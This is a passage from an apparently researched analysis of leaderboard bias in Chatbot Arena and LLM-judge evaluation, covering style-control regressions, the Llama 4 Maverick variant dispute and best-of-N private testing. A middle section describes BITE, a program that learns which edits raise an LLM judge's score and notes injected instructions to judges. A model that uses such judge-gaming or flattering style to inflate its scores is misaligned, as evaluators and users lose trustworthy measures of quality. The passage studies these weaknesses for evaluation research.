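log-odds that A wins = (βA − βB) + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4

Here the β values are the models' strengths, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature on the vote. The style-controlled ranking uses only the β values. Unlike the φ in AlpacaEval's correction, each γ is the same for every model.

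The operators divide each difference by the sum of the two values before normalising it. A 20-token gap therefore becomes 20/1020, or 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one normalised unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer gains the equivalent of 43 Arena points, which gives it a 56% chance of beating an answer from an equally strong model. An extra unit of lists adds about five points.

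These coefficients depend on which other variables are in the regression. When the operators left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the formatting coefficients then include some of the effect of length.

| Model | Overall rank: raw | Overall rank: style-controlled | Hard prompts: raw | Hard prompts: style-controlled |
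|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The two small models fell furthest, and xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped twelve places. The operators counted Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts. Claude 3 Opus gained two places when they controlled for length alone and eight when they controlled for formatting alone, so its plain layout seems to have hurt its ranking more than its brevity did. The top of the ranking hardly changed, and ChatGPT-4o-latest came first with or without the controls.

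Style control began as an optional view. An April 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still showed it in a separate column beside the main rank. xAI's Grok-3 was first in the main ranking and third with style control. In May, LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, still described style control as a feature of the site. It was evidently the default by 26 August 2025, because Arena's changelog records that the operators returned their search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores while they studied style there. Headline Arena scores from 2024 and 2026 therefore measure somewhat different things.

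### Tone and emoji

In April 2025 the operators extended the method to emotional expression. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each model's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They also counted emoji.

Replies with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time. The operators attribute this to some visitors asking a chatbot to insult them and being pleased when it does.

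The 64% figure does not adjust for the length of the cheerful replies or the strength of the models that wrote them. In the full regression, the tone coefficients lay between −0.043 and 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The emoji coefficient was −0.004. Adjusting for tone still raised Claude 3.7 and lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which the operators, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), called "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

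The length coefficient changed little, from 0.249 in 2024 to 0.238 in April 2025, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style coefficients as fairly stable in data up to July 2025.

### Restyling an answer for a particular judge

A developer can also search for preferences that nobody has listed yet. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, built a program called BITE that learns by trial and error which features an LLM judge rewards. It starts from a good answer. In each round, it picks one of its best versions so far and one of eight kinds of edit, such as making the text wordier or changing its tone. A helper model makes the edit, the judge scores the result, and BITE uses the change in score to update its estimates of which edits work.

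To select an edit, BITE turns the question and the current answer into a vector x, a list of numbers that represents their content. It then applies the edit b with the highest value of

x·θb + α√(x·Ab⁻¹x)

The first part is the edit's predicted gain, based on similar texts. The second part is larger for edits the program has rarely tried on such texts, and α sets the second part's weight. Statisticians call this kind of task a contextual bandit problem, after a gambler who has to learn which slot machine pays best while playing them. The program has no access to the judge's internals, and Yang and colleagues limited it to 25 interactions.

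BITE was tested on questions from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto with five judges, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The restyled answer scored higher than the original in more than 65% of cases. Average gains ranged from 1.3 points with Llama-3.3-70B to 2.0 with Qwen3-235B, on a scale from 1 to 9. These gains were larger than those from any of the injected instructions to the judge, although each instruction had only one attempt. BITE also worked on factual questions, where presentation should matter least.

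Yang and colleagues report that most of the rewritten answers kept over 90% of their original meaning. They used a language model to measure this, so the check, like the scores, depends on a model's judgment.

Some of the gain comes from trying many times and keeping the best result. Yang and colleagues compared BITE with two simpler programs, and the clearest figures come from a separate test on automated reviews of research papers. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewer, the papers started at 5.67 points. Repeated general rewriting for clarity raised the score to 6.84, choosing at random among the eight edits raised it to 7.31, and BITE raised it to 7.63. Learning the judge's preferences therefore added only about 0.3 of the nearly two points gained, so a developer could get most of the benefit with a simpler program.

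All five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and those with more italics. Otherwise their preferences differed and sometimes conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave them lower scores. An answer tailored to one judge often did not score well with another.

Yang and colleagues also adapted the operators' style control to judges' scores, subtracting the estimated effect of simple features such as length and headers. The scores hardly changed, which is a little odd since every judge rewarded length. This suggests that most of the gain came from features the adjustment didn't cover. Yang and colleagues did not test the live Chatbot Arena, where people vote and the regression also includes the models' strengths.

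### What human voters reward

The harshest criticism of the human voters comes from Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells human evaluation to AI developers. Surge reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that visitors skim responses for two seconds and choose whichever is longest and has the most bold text and emoji, even if it is wrong.

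In one of its two examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so anyone who followed this advice would have had far too much batter. In the other, voters preferred an answer that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

The examples show that such votes happen. The 52% is much harder to interpret, because Surge does not explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. Two people choosing at random between A and B would disagree half the time, so taken at face value the figure means that the votes are no better than random choices. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement between voters and expert raters in the platform's founding paper. The figure would be more plausible if Surge had picked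 close contests, where sensible people often differ. The claim about emoji also conflicts with the operators' coefficient of almost zero.

Surge's claim about length is better supported, and Scale AI, a competitor that also sells data and evaluation, has better data on it. Scale AI runs a leaderboard inside its chat application and admits only verified users, with one account each. More than half of them have an advanced or professional degree. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers that were 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These are raw rates, so the longer answers may also have come from better models. But they make it unlikely that only careless anonymous visitors prefer longer answers. Controlling for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5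 Flash from fifth to tenth.

None of these figures for length and tone measures how often voters reward a confident or flattering mistake, because they don't include whether the answers were correct. To test this directly, experts could check both answers to factual questions without seeing the vote, and researchers could count how often the wrong one won. They could then compare cases where the wrong answer was longer or more self-assured with cases where it was not. Outside researchers could use the 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in July 2025 with votes, token counts and formatting counts.

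### When good presentation is part of a good answer

People may have sensible reasons to prefer a longer or better-formatted answer. Someone cooking from a recipe, for example, can follow numbered steps more easily than a solid paragraph. A regression that removes the effect of lists from the score therefore also removes some of the credit for being useful. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their measure makes the simplifying assumption that people want to compare models as if both wrote equally long answers. The operators of Chatbot Arena suspended their style adjustment for search because they found that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

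The regression used to adjust for length already has a term for each model's average strength, so it estimates the effect of length by comparing battles in which the same models wrote more or less than usual. It then applies that effect to each model's typical length. This separates a model's strength from its wordiness if the longer answers won only because of their length. If they won partly because they were better, the adjustment may also remove some real quality.

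But a longer answer may also be a better one. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression cannot separate the value of the reasoning from the appeal of the length, so it attributes both to length. If half of the 43-point effect came from better content, a model that writes one unit more than its rivals would lose 43 points in the adjustment when it should lose about 21.

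Scale AI's adjustment for loading time shows how this could happen. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale suspects they associate waiting with more careful thought. When Scale controlled for loading time, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. But the thinking versions of Claude did beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Extended thinking causes both the delay and the better answers, so adjusting for the delay may also penalise a model for answering better.

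Adjusting for formatting seems more justified in the case of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which often returned plain text through the interface that Scale used. Users marked them down for it, and with formatting controlled, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. The plain text may have inconvenienced Scale's users, but it was weak evidence about the model's ability.

The regression can also remove too little of the effect of style, because a developer who knows which features the operators control for can optimize others, such as flattery or an authoritative tone.

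Leaderboard operators could measure the effect of formatting with an experiment. They could take one answer, prepare a version with the same words and no formatting, and show visitors one or the other at random against the same rival. The difference in win rates would be the effect of formatting. LMSYS announced in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of this sort. Length is harder to test this way, because adding 500 words to an answer also adds content for visitors to judge.

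## The Llama 4 Maverick variant entered in 2025

The best-known dispute about Chatbot Arena concerns a model that Meta had tuned for conversation. In April 2025 this model ranked second on the leaderboard, and Meta quoted its score when it launched Llama 4 Maverick, a different model that anyone could download. A week later the downloadable model entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

Critics accused Meta of entering a customised model, advertising that model's score beside a different product, and training Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark questions. The evidence for these three accusations differs a great deal, though people often treat them as one.

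### The announcement of 5 April

Meta launched Llama 4 on Saturday, 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), presented two models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Maverick was the larger. Meta claimed that Maverick had an excellent ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of Meta's generative AI group, used the same words in a launch post that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above the experimental version on LMArena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

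The sentence is literally true, but a performance-to-cost ratio is meaningful only if both figures describe the same model, and the Arena score came from a version that was not available. Even if the two versions cost the same per token, the experimental one wrote longer answers, so its answers would have cost more.

Elsewhere in its launch material, Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality". The Verge, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces, called this fine print and credited the news site TechCrunch with reporting it first.

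### What the operators did

People who tried the downloadable Maverick soon noticed that it behaved differently from the one on Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), testers saw the difference even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins).

The operators responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison also copied. They publicly released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, and a page for browsing them appeared on Hugging Face the same day. They promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and publish its results shortly. They also wrote that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected from companies, that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and that they were updating their rules.

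The operators did not accuse Meta of breaking a particular rule, and did not explain why they had listed a model with "Experimental" in its name.

The result for the downloadable version followed within days. The Decoder reported on 12 April that it ranked 32nd.

### What the published battles show

The Decoder reported that the experimental version's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. Digital Watch described the downloadable version as more concise and less expressive. In a comment in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, one reader who looked through the battles said it was hard to find an answer that did not open with "That's a very insightful question!" or something similar.

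Chen and colleagues published an answer that month that illustrates the style, although they don't name the model that wrote it. A visitor asks which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The reply calls this "a very specific and delightful question", adds emoji of a film camera and a dog, and names James Dean. It then continues for several paragraphs, with more emoji, a list of sources and stories about the dog riding in Dean's Porsche. A visitor who doesn't already know the answer can't tell from the reply whether it is right.

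The emoji were the most noticeable part of the style and probably the least useful, since they had almost no effect on votes in Chen and colleagues' regression. The effect of praising the user is harder to assess, because the regression did not measure flattery separately from a positive tone.

The published battles compare the experimental version with other companies' models, so they don't directly measure how it differs from the downloadable Maverick. Anyone could measure the difference by giving the downloadable model the same prompts and comparing the answers.

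### How far apart the two versions were

Ranks are a poor guide to the size of a difference when many models have similar scores, so the fall from second place to 32nd may look larger than it was. In late November 2026, for example, only 34 points separated the first model from the fifteenth. The Decoder also warned that the differences between models on the April 2025 leaderboard were often marginal.

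The Bradley-Terry formula converts a gap in points into an expected result between the two versions of Maverick.

| Experimental version's lead | Its expected share of wins against the downloadable version |
|---|---|
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 150 points | 70% |
| 200 points | 76% |

Even with a lead of 150 points, the experimental version would lose three battles in ten. Arena has since released the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset, so anyone can check the scores behind the two ranks.

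Style control accounts for only part of the drop. With it switched on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder. If the two versions had differed only in length and formatting, they should have ranked close together on the adjusted leaderboard. The comparison is rough, because the other version's 32nd place comes from the unadjusted ranking, and a more concise model would probably have ranked somewhat higher after the adjustment. Still, the gap between fifth and 32nd suggests that the tuning also changed things that style control doesn't measure. It may have made the answers more flattering, or made some of them more helpful.

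Al-Dahle offered a different explanation for the mixed reports about Llama 4. He wrote that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and that the services hosting them would need several days to get their implementations right. This may well explain why the downloadable model did better on some services than on others, and a faulty setup could have lost it some votes. But implementation problems do not explain the difference between the two versions, because Meta itself described the one on Chatbot Arena as a special chat version.

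The 32nd place also doesn't show that the downloadable Maverick was a bad model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models independently, gave it 49 points on an index of seven standard tests, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four points behind DeepSeek's V3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did poorly on Chatbot Arena, ranking below Qwen 2.5, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But the downloadable Maverick was weak at understanding long stories. On a test of this skill, it answered 28.1% of questions correctly at a length of 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6%. Few visitors to Chatbot Arena are likely to enter texts that long before they vote, so neither version's rank would have revealed this weakness.

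### Entering a customised model

Meta does not deny that it customised the model. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", and Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before launch. Meta argues that it never hid the customisation, since the model's full name on the leaderboard was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

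Tuning a model for conversation is ordinary practice, and few chatbots could enter a leaderboard that disqualified models tuned for human preference. Meta said in its announcement that it had also trained the downloadable Maverick with reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The Decoder thought it likely that other companies optimize their models for such benchmarks too.

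Companies were allowed to test models like this one, but it may not have belonged on the public leaderboard. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that no rule specifically prohibited companies from testing customised versions. The rules that LMSYS (2024) had published the previous May let companies test unreleased models under an anonymous label, but the operators were then supposed to send the results to the company privately and take the model off the site. The rules reserved the public leaderboard for models that outsiders could use by downloading the weights or through a programming interface or a public service.

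The experimental version was not the model that Meta offered for download. It might still have qualified for the leaderboard if Meta had been running it in Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta announced that the assistant had begun using Llama 4 but did not specify which version. If the experimental version wasn't available anywhere, the operators broke their own rules by listing it.

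The operators have never really addressed this. A few weeks later, LMArena maintained in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had always published results only for publicly available models. This is hard to reconcile with the score of 1417, unless LMArena counted availability through Meta AI as public. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Meta's competitor Cohere, concluded from the case that a model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

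Meta has a reasonable defence against this accusation, because it submitted the model under a name that marked it as experimental, and the operators decided to publish the result.

### Advertising the score beside a different product

The accusation about advertising is much better supported, because most of the evidence is in Meta's own announcement. Meta cited the score of 1417 while praising Maverick, in a summary that ended by inviting readers to download Scout and Maverick that same day. Meta did not warn anywhere in the announcement that the downloadable model might score differently.

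The words "experimental chat version" were a partial disclosure, but a reader could easily take them to mean an early build of the same model. To understand the score, a developer needed to know that the experimental version behaved differently and was not the one on offer. Meta hinted at the difference in behavior in its note about conversationality. But heise online observed that Meta did not tell readers that the results did not apply to the freely available model.

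At least some readers misunderstood. Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models*, a news report on the launch, said in its headline that the Llama 4 models beat GPT-4o and Grok 3 on the leaderboard. Its summary attributed the score of 1417 to "the Llama 4 Maverick model", without the word "experimental". A developer who chose Maverick because of that report would have got the model that ranked 32nd.

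The Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 4* called the results "fake" and criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main marketing claim. "Fake" goes too far, because real visitors cast the votes and the experimental version earned its score under the same blind procedure as its rivals. The second criticism is fairer, because if Meta had published the experimental version's weights too, other people could have used it and checked how good it was.

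*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models whose title closely resembles that of Meta's announcement, treats the 1417 figure more cautiously. It classes the figure as a marketing claim, separately from the benchmark results in Meta's model card, the technical description that comes with a model.

This does not prove that Meta intended to deceive anyone. Meta would have been unlikely to put "experimental" in the model's name and in the announcement if it had wanted to hide the difference. Still, it benefited from the misunderstanding and could have prevented it with one more sentence.

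### Training on benchmark answers

The most serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions and answers researchers use to measure a model's abilities. A model that has memorised the answers to a mathematics test can score highly without being good at mathematics. Al-Dahle denied the accusation, writing, "that's simply not true and we would never do that".

The Chatbot Arena case has little bearing on this accusation. Visitors write their own prompts and there is no answer key, so a model can't reach second place by memorising one. The published battles show that voters liked the model's style, which is evidence of tuning for preference but doesn't show how Meta obtained its scores on mathematics or coding tests. Differences in quality between hosting services don't help settle the accusation either, since a badly configured copy of an honestly trained model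 would also disappoint its users.

Al-Dahle was not neutral, so his denial doesn't settle the question. A better test would be to compare the model's results on old, published questions with its results on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If its scores dropped much more on the new questions than those of comparable models, the suspicion would have some support.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and had lost confidence in everyone involved.

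LeCun described choosing a different version of the model for each benchmark. He did not claim in these remarks that Meta had trained on test answers, though some people took them as confirmation of that suspicion. His description matches what was already known about Chatbot Arena, where Meta used a chat version, and his plural "benchmarks" suggests that Meta did the same on others. If so, Meta's table of results combined scores from several models, and a user who downloaded one of them could not have expected it to achieve all the advertised scores.

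LeCun was senior enough for his account to be taken seriously. However, Al-Dahle led the generative AI group, and LeCun did not explain in the quoted remarks how he knew what the team had done. He was also leaving to found his own company, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes the interview as a broad attack on Meta's AI operation. His remarks support the view that Meta chose versions to suit the benchmarks, but they do not identify which other benchmarks or versions were involved.

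### What the operators now require

The operators promised in April 2025 to change their rules and did so gradually. The table compares the published versions of the policy.

| Rules as of | Which models could be on the leaderboard | What applied to versions tested before release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Models that outsiders can use through open weights, a programming interface or a public service | Results go to the company in private |
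| Mid-2025 | Models "generally available to the public" by one of the same routes | Companies may test several variants |
| September 2025 | As before | A score based on earlier votes stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive |
| April 2026 | As before, plus models with a public promise of release within two weeks | For these early releases, the company confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical |
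| October 2026 | Companies' own models, available worldwide, plus early releases on similar terms | As before |

The first revision did little to prevent a repeat. The mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* asked for transparent pricing and documentation for models available through an API. It also required outside companies that build services on other developers' models to keep the listed version unchanged. It did not apply this rule to companies entering their own models, as Meta had done, or require that the version people voted on be the version the company released.

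The rules LMArena (2025) published on 8 September addressed the problem more directly. If a company tests a model anonymously and then releases it, the operators mark its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. A special version can still produce a flattering score on launch day, but the score should fall as people vote on the released model.

How far the score falls depends on whether the operators still count the old votes, which the policy does not specify. Suppose an experimental version scored 1400 on 3,000 votes, and the released version then performed at a level of 1300 on another 3,000 against similar opponents. If the operators pooled all the votes, the released model would score about 1350, which is 50 points too high, though the excess would shrink as more votes arrived. If they counted only the new votes, it would score about 1300.

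Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) responds most clearly to the Maverick case in its rule about identical models. Companies can now have a score published at launch, before the official release, if the model is already available for direct chat on Arena's site. In return, they must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be the same one. If it differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested.

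Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the version in force in late October 2026, retains this rule and also requires companies to keep a listed model's API accessible for at least 30 days after launch. Once the operators begin testing a public model, they do not stop, and they publish the score whatever it is.

Under these rules, Meta could not have kept the experimental version on the leaderboard without releasing it to the public. Enforcement is less certain, because the operators rely on the company's written word and do not explain how they would discover a difference between the tested and released models. Outsiders can run an open-weights model themselves and compare its answers, much as Llama 4's users did. They can test a closed model only through the company's own service, where ordinary updates could also explain any change they find.

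The rules of September 2025 and April 2026 also let a company choose the system prompt for its listed model, so it could customise the model's responses without changing the model itself. A single added request for detail had raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval. The October 2026 rules omit the sentence allowing companies to choose a system prompt, but do not explicitly ban the practice.

A company could still do much of what Meta did in 2025. It could offer a chat-tuned model in its own app, which would qualify as a public service, and release different weights under a similar name. The leaderboard's operators could list the app's model under their policy, which has no rule against the company quoting that model's score to advertise the weights.

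## Testing many versions in private and publishing the best

In the weeks before Meta's experimental Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, visitors to the site unknowingly voted on other unreleased Meta models. These were private variants, versions of a model that a company tests on the leaderboard under an alias before release. Only the company learns their scores. A company that tests N variants and publishes only the highest-scoring one has made a best-of-N submission.

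In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, released in April 2025 and presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, Singh and colleagues mainly criticise best-of-N submission. They argue that it inflates scores and favours the few companies that use it heavily. The operators reply that it helps companies find their best model and that any inflation soon disappears.

### How outsiders counted the variants

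The operators seem to remove private variants' battles from the data they release, so Singh and colleagues looked for the variants on the live site. Between January and March 2025, they ran a script that started about 150 battles a day and asked both anonymous models, "Who are you?" It then asked a question both models should get right, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The site then revealed the two models' names. Private variants had aliases such as "kronus" or "goblin", and the researchers assigned each alias to the company that the model had named. The script's votes didn't distort the ranking, because the operators discard votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity.

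"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 64 private models in a sample of 5,864 battles, including 27 from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. A smaller sample from the separate leaderboard for models that can read images included 16 more from Meta, for a total of 43. The paper found no private models from universities.

Models are sometimes wrong about who made them, so these counts are approximate. The model called "kronus" named Meta 73 times, but "unicorn-engine-4" identified itself only once. Nine of the 27 models attributed to Meta called themselves Llama without naming Meta as their trainer, and a model that another company had built on Llama might have done the same. The counts may also be too low, because 14 more aliases never named a maker and the script could easily have missed short tests. Meta undoubtedly made heavy use of private testing. The operators confirmed that they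 "helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4", in a statement quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

It is less clear how many of these variants competed for the same release. Singh and colleagues connect Google's ten with the launch of its open-weight model Gemma 3, but only one of the ten called itself Gemma. Llama 4 came in more than one size, and some of Meta's variants may have been improved successors of earlier ones. The number of variants tested for any single published score could therefore be well below 27. Only Meta and the leaderboard's operators know the variants' scores, so the count doesn't prove that Meta published the highest.

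Singh and colleagues suspect that companies were already testing many versions in private before the period their data covers. On 14 November 2024, a Google Gemini model took first place. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o overtook it on 20 November, and a new Gemini version regained first place for Google the next day. They think a company is unlikely to take the lead twice in one week without testing several variants at once. This is plausible, although Google might simply have finished two versions a week apart.

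Eight of the paper's 13 authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They include Sara Hooker, a senior author who was Cohere's vice-president of research, according to BetaKit. The paper discloses that the study began after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. The operators have an interest too, since Arena offers evaluations to customers including model developers, according to its *FAQ*.

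### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose a company enters N identical copies of a model with true strength μ. Each copy gets a slightly different score because different visitors vote on it. The scores scatter around μ with standard deviation σ. Their average is close to μ, but the highest is usually above it.

To see why, let F(x) be the probability that one copy scores below x. The highest score is below x only if all N copies score below x, and the probability of that is F(x) multiplied by itself N times. This is smaller than F(x), so the highest score tends to be larger than a typical one. Singh and colleagues prove that the expected difference is

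E[highest score] − μ = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

The expression in brackets is positive wherever F(x) lies between 0 and 1, so taking the best of two or more scores biases the result upward whenever the scores have any spread.

The bias is easiest to calculate for two copies. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap is 1.13σ, so the higher score is on average 0.56σ above μ. For larger N, the bias has to be calculated by numerical integration, and is 1.54σ for ten copies and 2.0σ for 27.

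The standard error of a score, σ, shrinks as the number of votes grows. A 95% interval of ±20 points, which takes about 1,150 votes, corresponds to a σ of 10.2 points. At that σ, the best of 27 identical copies of a model would score about 20 points too high by luck alone. With 3,000 votes each, σ is 6.3 points and the excess is 13 points.

Real variants also differ in strength, and this adds to the scatter. If their true scores have a standard deviation of σ_true and the voting noise has one of σ_noise, the observed scores have a standard deviation of

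σ_total = √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

The table shows how far the highest score is expected to exceed the variants' average true score. The last column assumes the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an example but did not measure.

| Variants tested | Lead in standard deviations | Identical copies, ±20 interval | Identical copies, 3,000 votes each | Different variants, 3,000 votes each |
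|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 points | 10 points | 32 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 23 points | 14 points | 47 points |

The first few variants bring most of the gain, and going from 27 to 50 adds little. Singh and colleagues' figures for 50 variants are somewhat higher, 18 points for identical copies and 56 for different ones, because they multiply the standard deviation by √(2 ln N), which is accurate only when N is extremely large. For 50 variants, this formula gives a multiplier of 2.80 instead of 2.25.

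Even the corrected figures are large compared with the gaps between the leading models. But the figures in the right-hand column depend on how much a company's variants really differ.

### The disputed simulation

Singh and colleagues tried to estimate the gain with a simulation. They drew up to 50 true scores from a normal distribution centred on 1200 points, kept the highest, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions. In the main text of the paper's second version, they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but in an appendix they describe the same simulation as showing a gain of 50 points from 20 variants.

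These two results are incompatible. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points in the variants' scores, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. With 27 variants, the number Meta had, the larger standard deviation would give a gain of 130 points and the smaller one 54.

In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the result is "entirely driven by the choice of V", the variance of the distribution. They are right, and Singh and colleagues do not justify their choice with data. The larger value looks high for candidates that are nearly ready for release, since it would mean that two variants of the same model typically differ by 73 points, enough for the better one to win 60% of their battles.

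The operators ran their own simulation, fitting the Bradley-Terry model and starting from real Chatbot Arena data. They reported a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which they call an order of magnitude less than Singh and colleagues claimed. But the operators simulated identical copies, while Singh and colleagues simulated variants of different strength. For identical copies, the simple calculation in the table gives 14 points, so the two sides hardly disagree about how much can be gained by luck.

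They disagree about whether the rest of the gain counts as bias. The operators complain that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. They argue that these differences are not a problem, because a benchmark is supposed to help select the best model.

The simulation also assumes that a company without private tests would pick a variant blindly. In practice, developers have their own raters and can run automatic tests such as Arena-Hard-Auto. Private testing helps only insofar as it predicts the public vote better than these methods do, and the simulation doesn't estimate the difference.

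The same problem affects a second simulation, in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one. Suppose company A's variants average 1200 points and company B's average 1220, both with a standard deviation of 20. If A tests ten variants with 3,000 votes each, its best one will score about 1232 on average and beat a random variant from B. But B would not submit a random variant, and if its own tests were any good, its entry would probably be stronger than its 1220 average.

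### Two tests on the live leaderboard

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy themselves. In March 2025, they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena's operators replied that the paper left out the confidence intervals they had supplied. They gave the scores as 1069 ±27 and 1054 +18/−22. These intervals overlap widely. They are wide enough that two identical copies of a model would differ by about 14 points on average by chance, so a gap of 15 or 17 points is unremarkable.

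This supports Singh and colleagues' argument more than it refutes it, because they claim that companies can benefit from this sort of chance difference. But a company that published the higher score instead of one picked at random would gain only about eight points on average, half of the 17-point gap. The four models in between also make the difference look more important than it was. The leaderboard's official ranks take the intervals into account, so two models several places apart in the list can share a rank.

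For a more realistic test, "The Leaderboard Illusion" submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were candidates for the final release, and each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. The higher-scoring version should win 55% of battles against the other, and choosing it would gain 19 points on average over picking at random.

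The paper gives no intervals for these scores. If they were as wide as those for the smaller model, the 38-point gap would be a little over two standard deviations, so the versions probably differed in strength. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those the models obtained, so it is unclear whether the two were chosen from a larger set of readings. One pair of models is also too small a sample to show how much variants usually differ.

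### What new votes correct

The operators' main reply was, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). The operators designed this policy to stop companies from simply reporting the highest score from their tests.

If the operators enforce the rule, a company cannot test 27 variants, advertise the best score and then release a different variant. The operators arguably failed to enforce it with the customised Maverick. Even when they do, a company can still release the variant that scored best. The operators then publish the released model's score, as promised, but that score is also the highest of 27.

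They also argue that the effect of luck soon disappears because people keep voting after the release. New visitors don't know that a model had a lucky run in private, and their votes will reflect its true strength. The more of the lead was luck, the more these votes will change the score.

Take 27 variants with a true standard deviation of 20 points and 3,000 votes each. The winner's score is on average 42 points above the variants' average. The share of this lead that reflects real strength is

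σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²) = 400 / (400 + 40) = 91%

About 38 points are therefore real and four are luck. The score would fall by about four points if the operators counted only new votes, and by two if they pooled the old votes with the same number of new ones. For 27 identical copies, the whole 13-point lead would be luck and would eventually disappear.

In an appendix responding to the operators' criticism, Singh and colleagues agree that the bias disappears for identical copies as votes accumulate. But they argue that companies test variants that differ from one another, and that the lead from these differences remains however many people vote.

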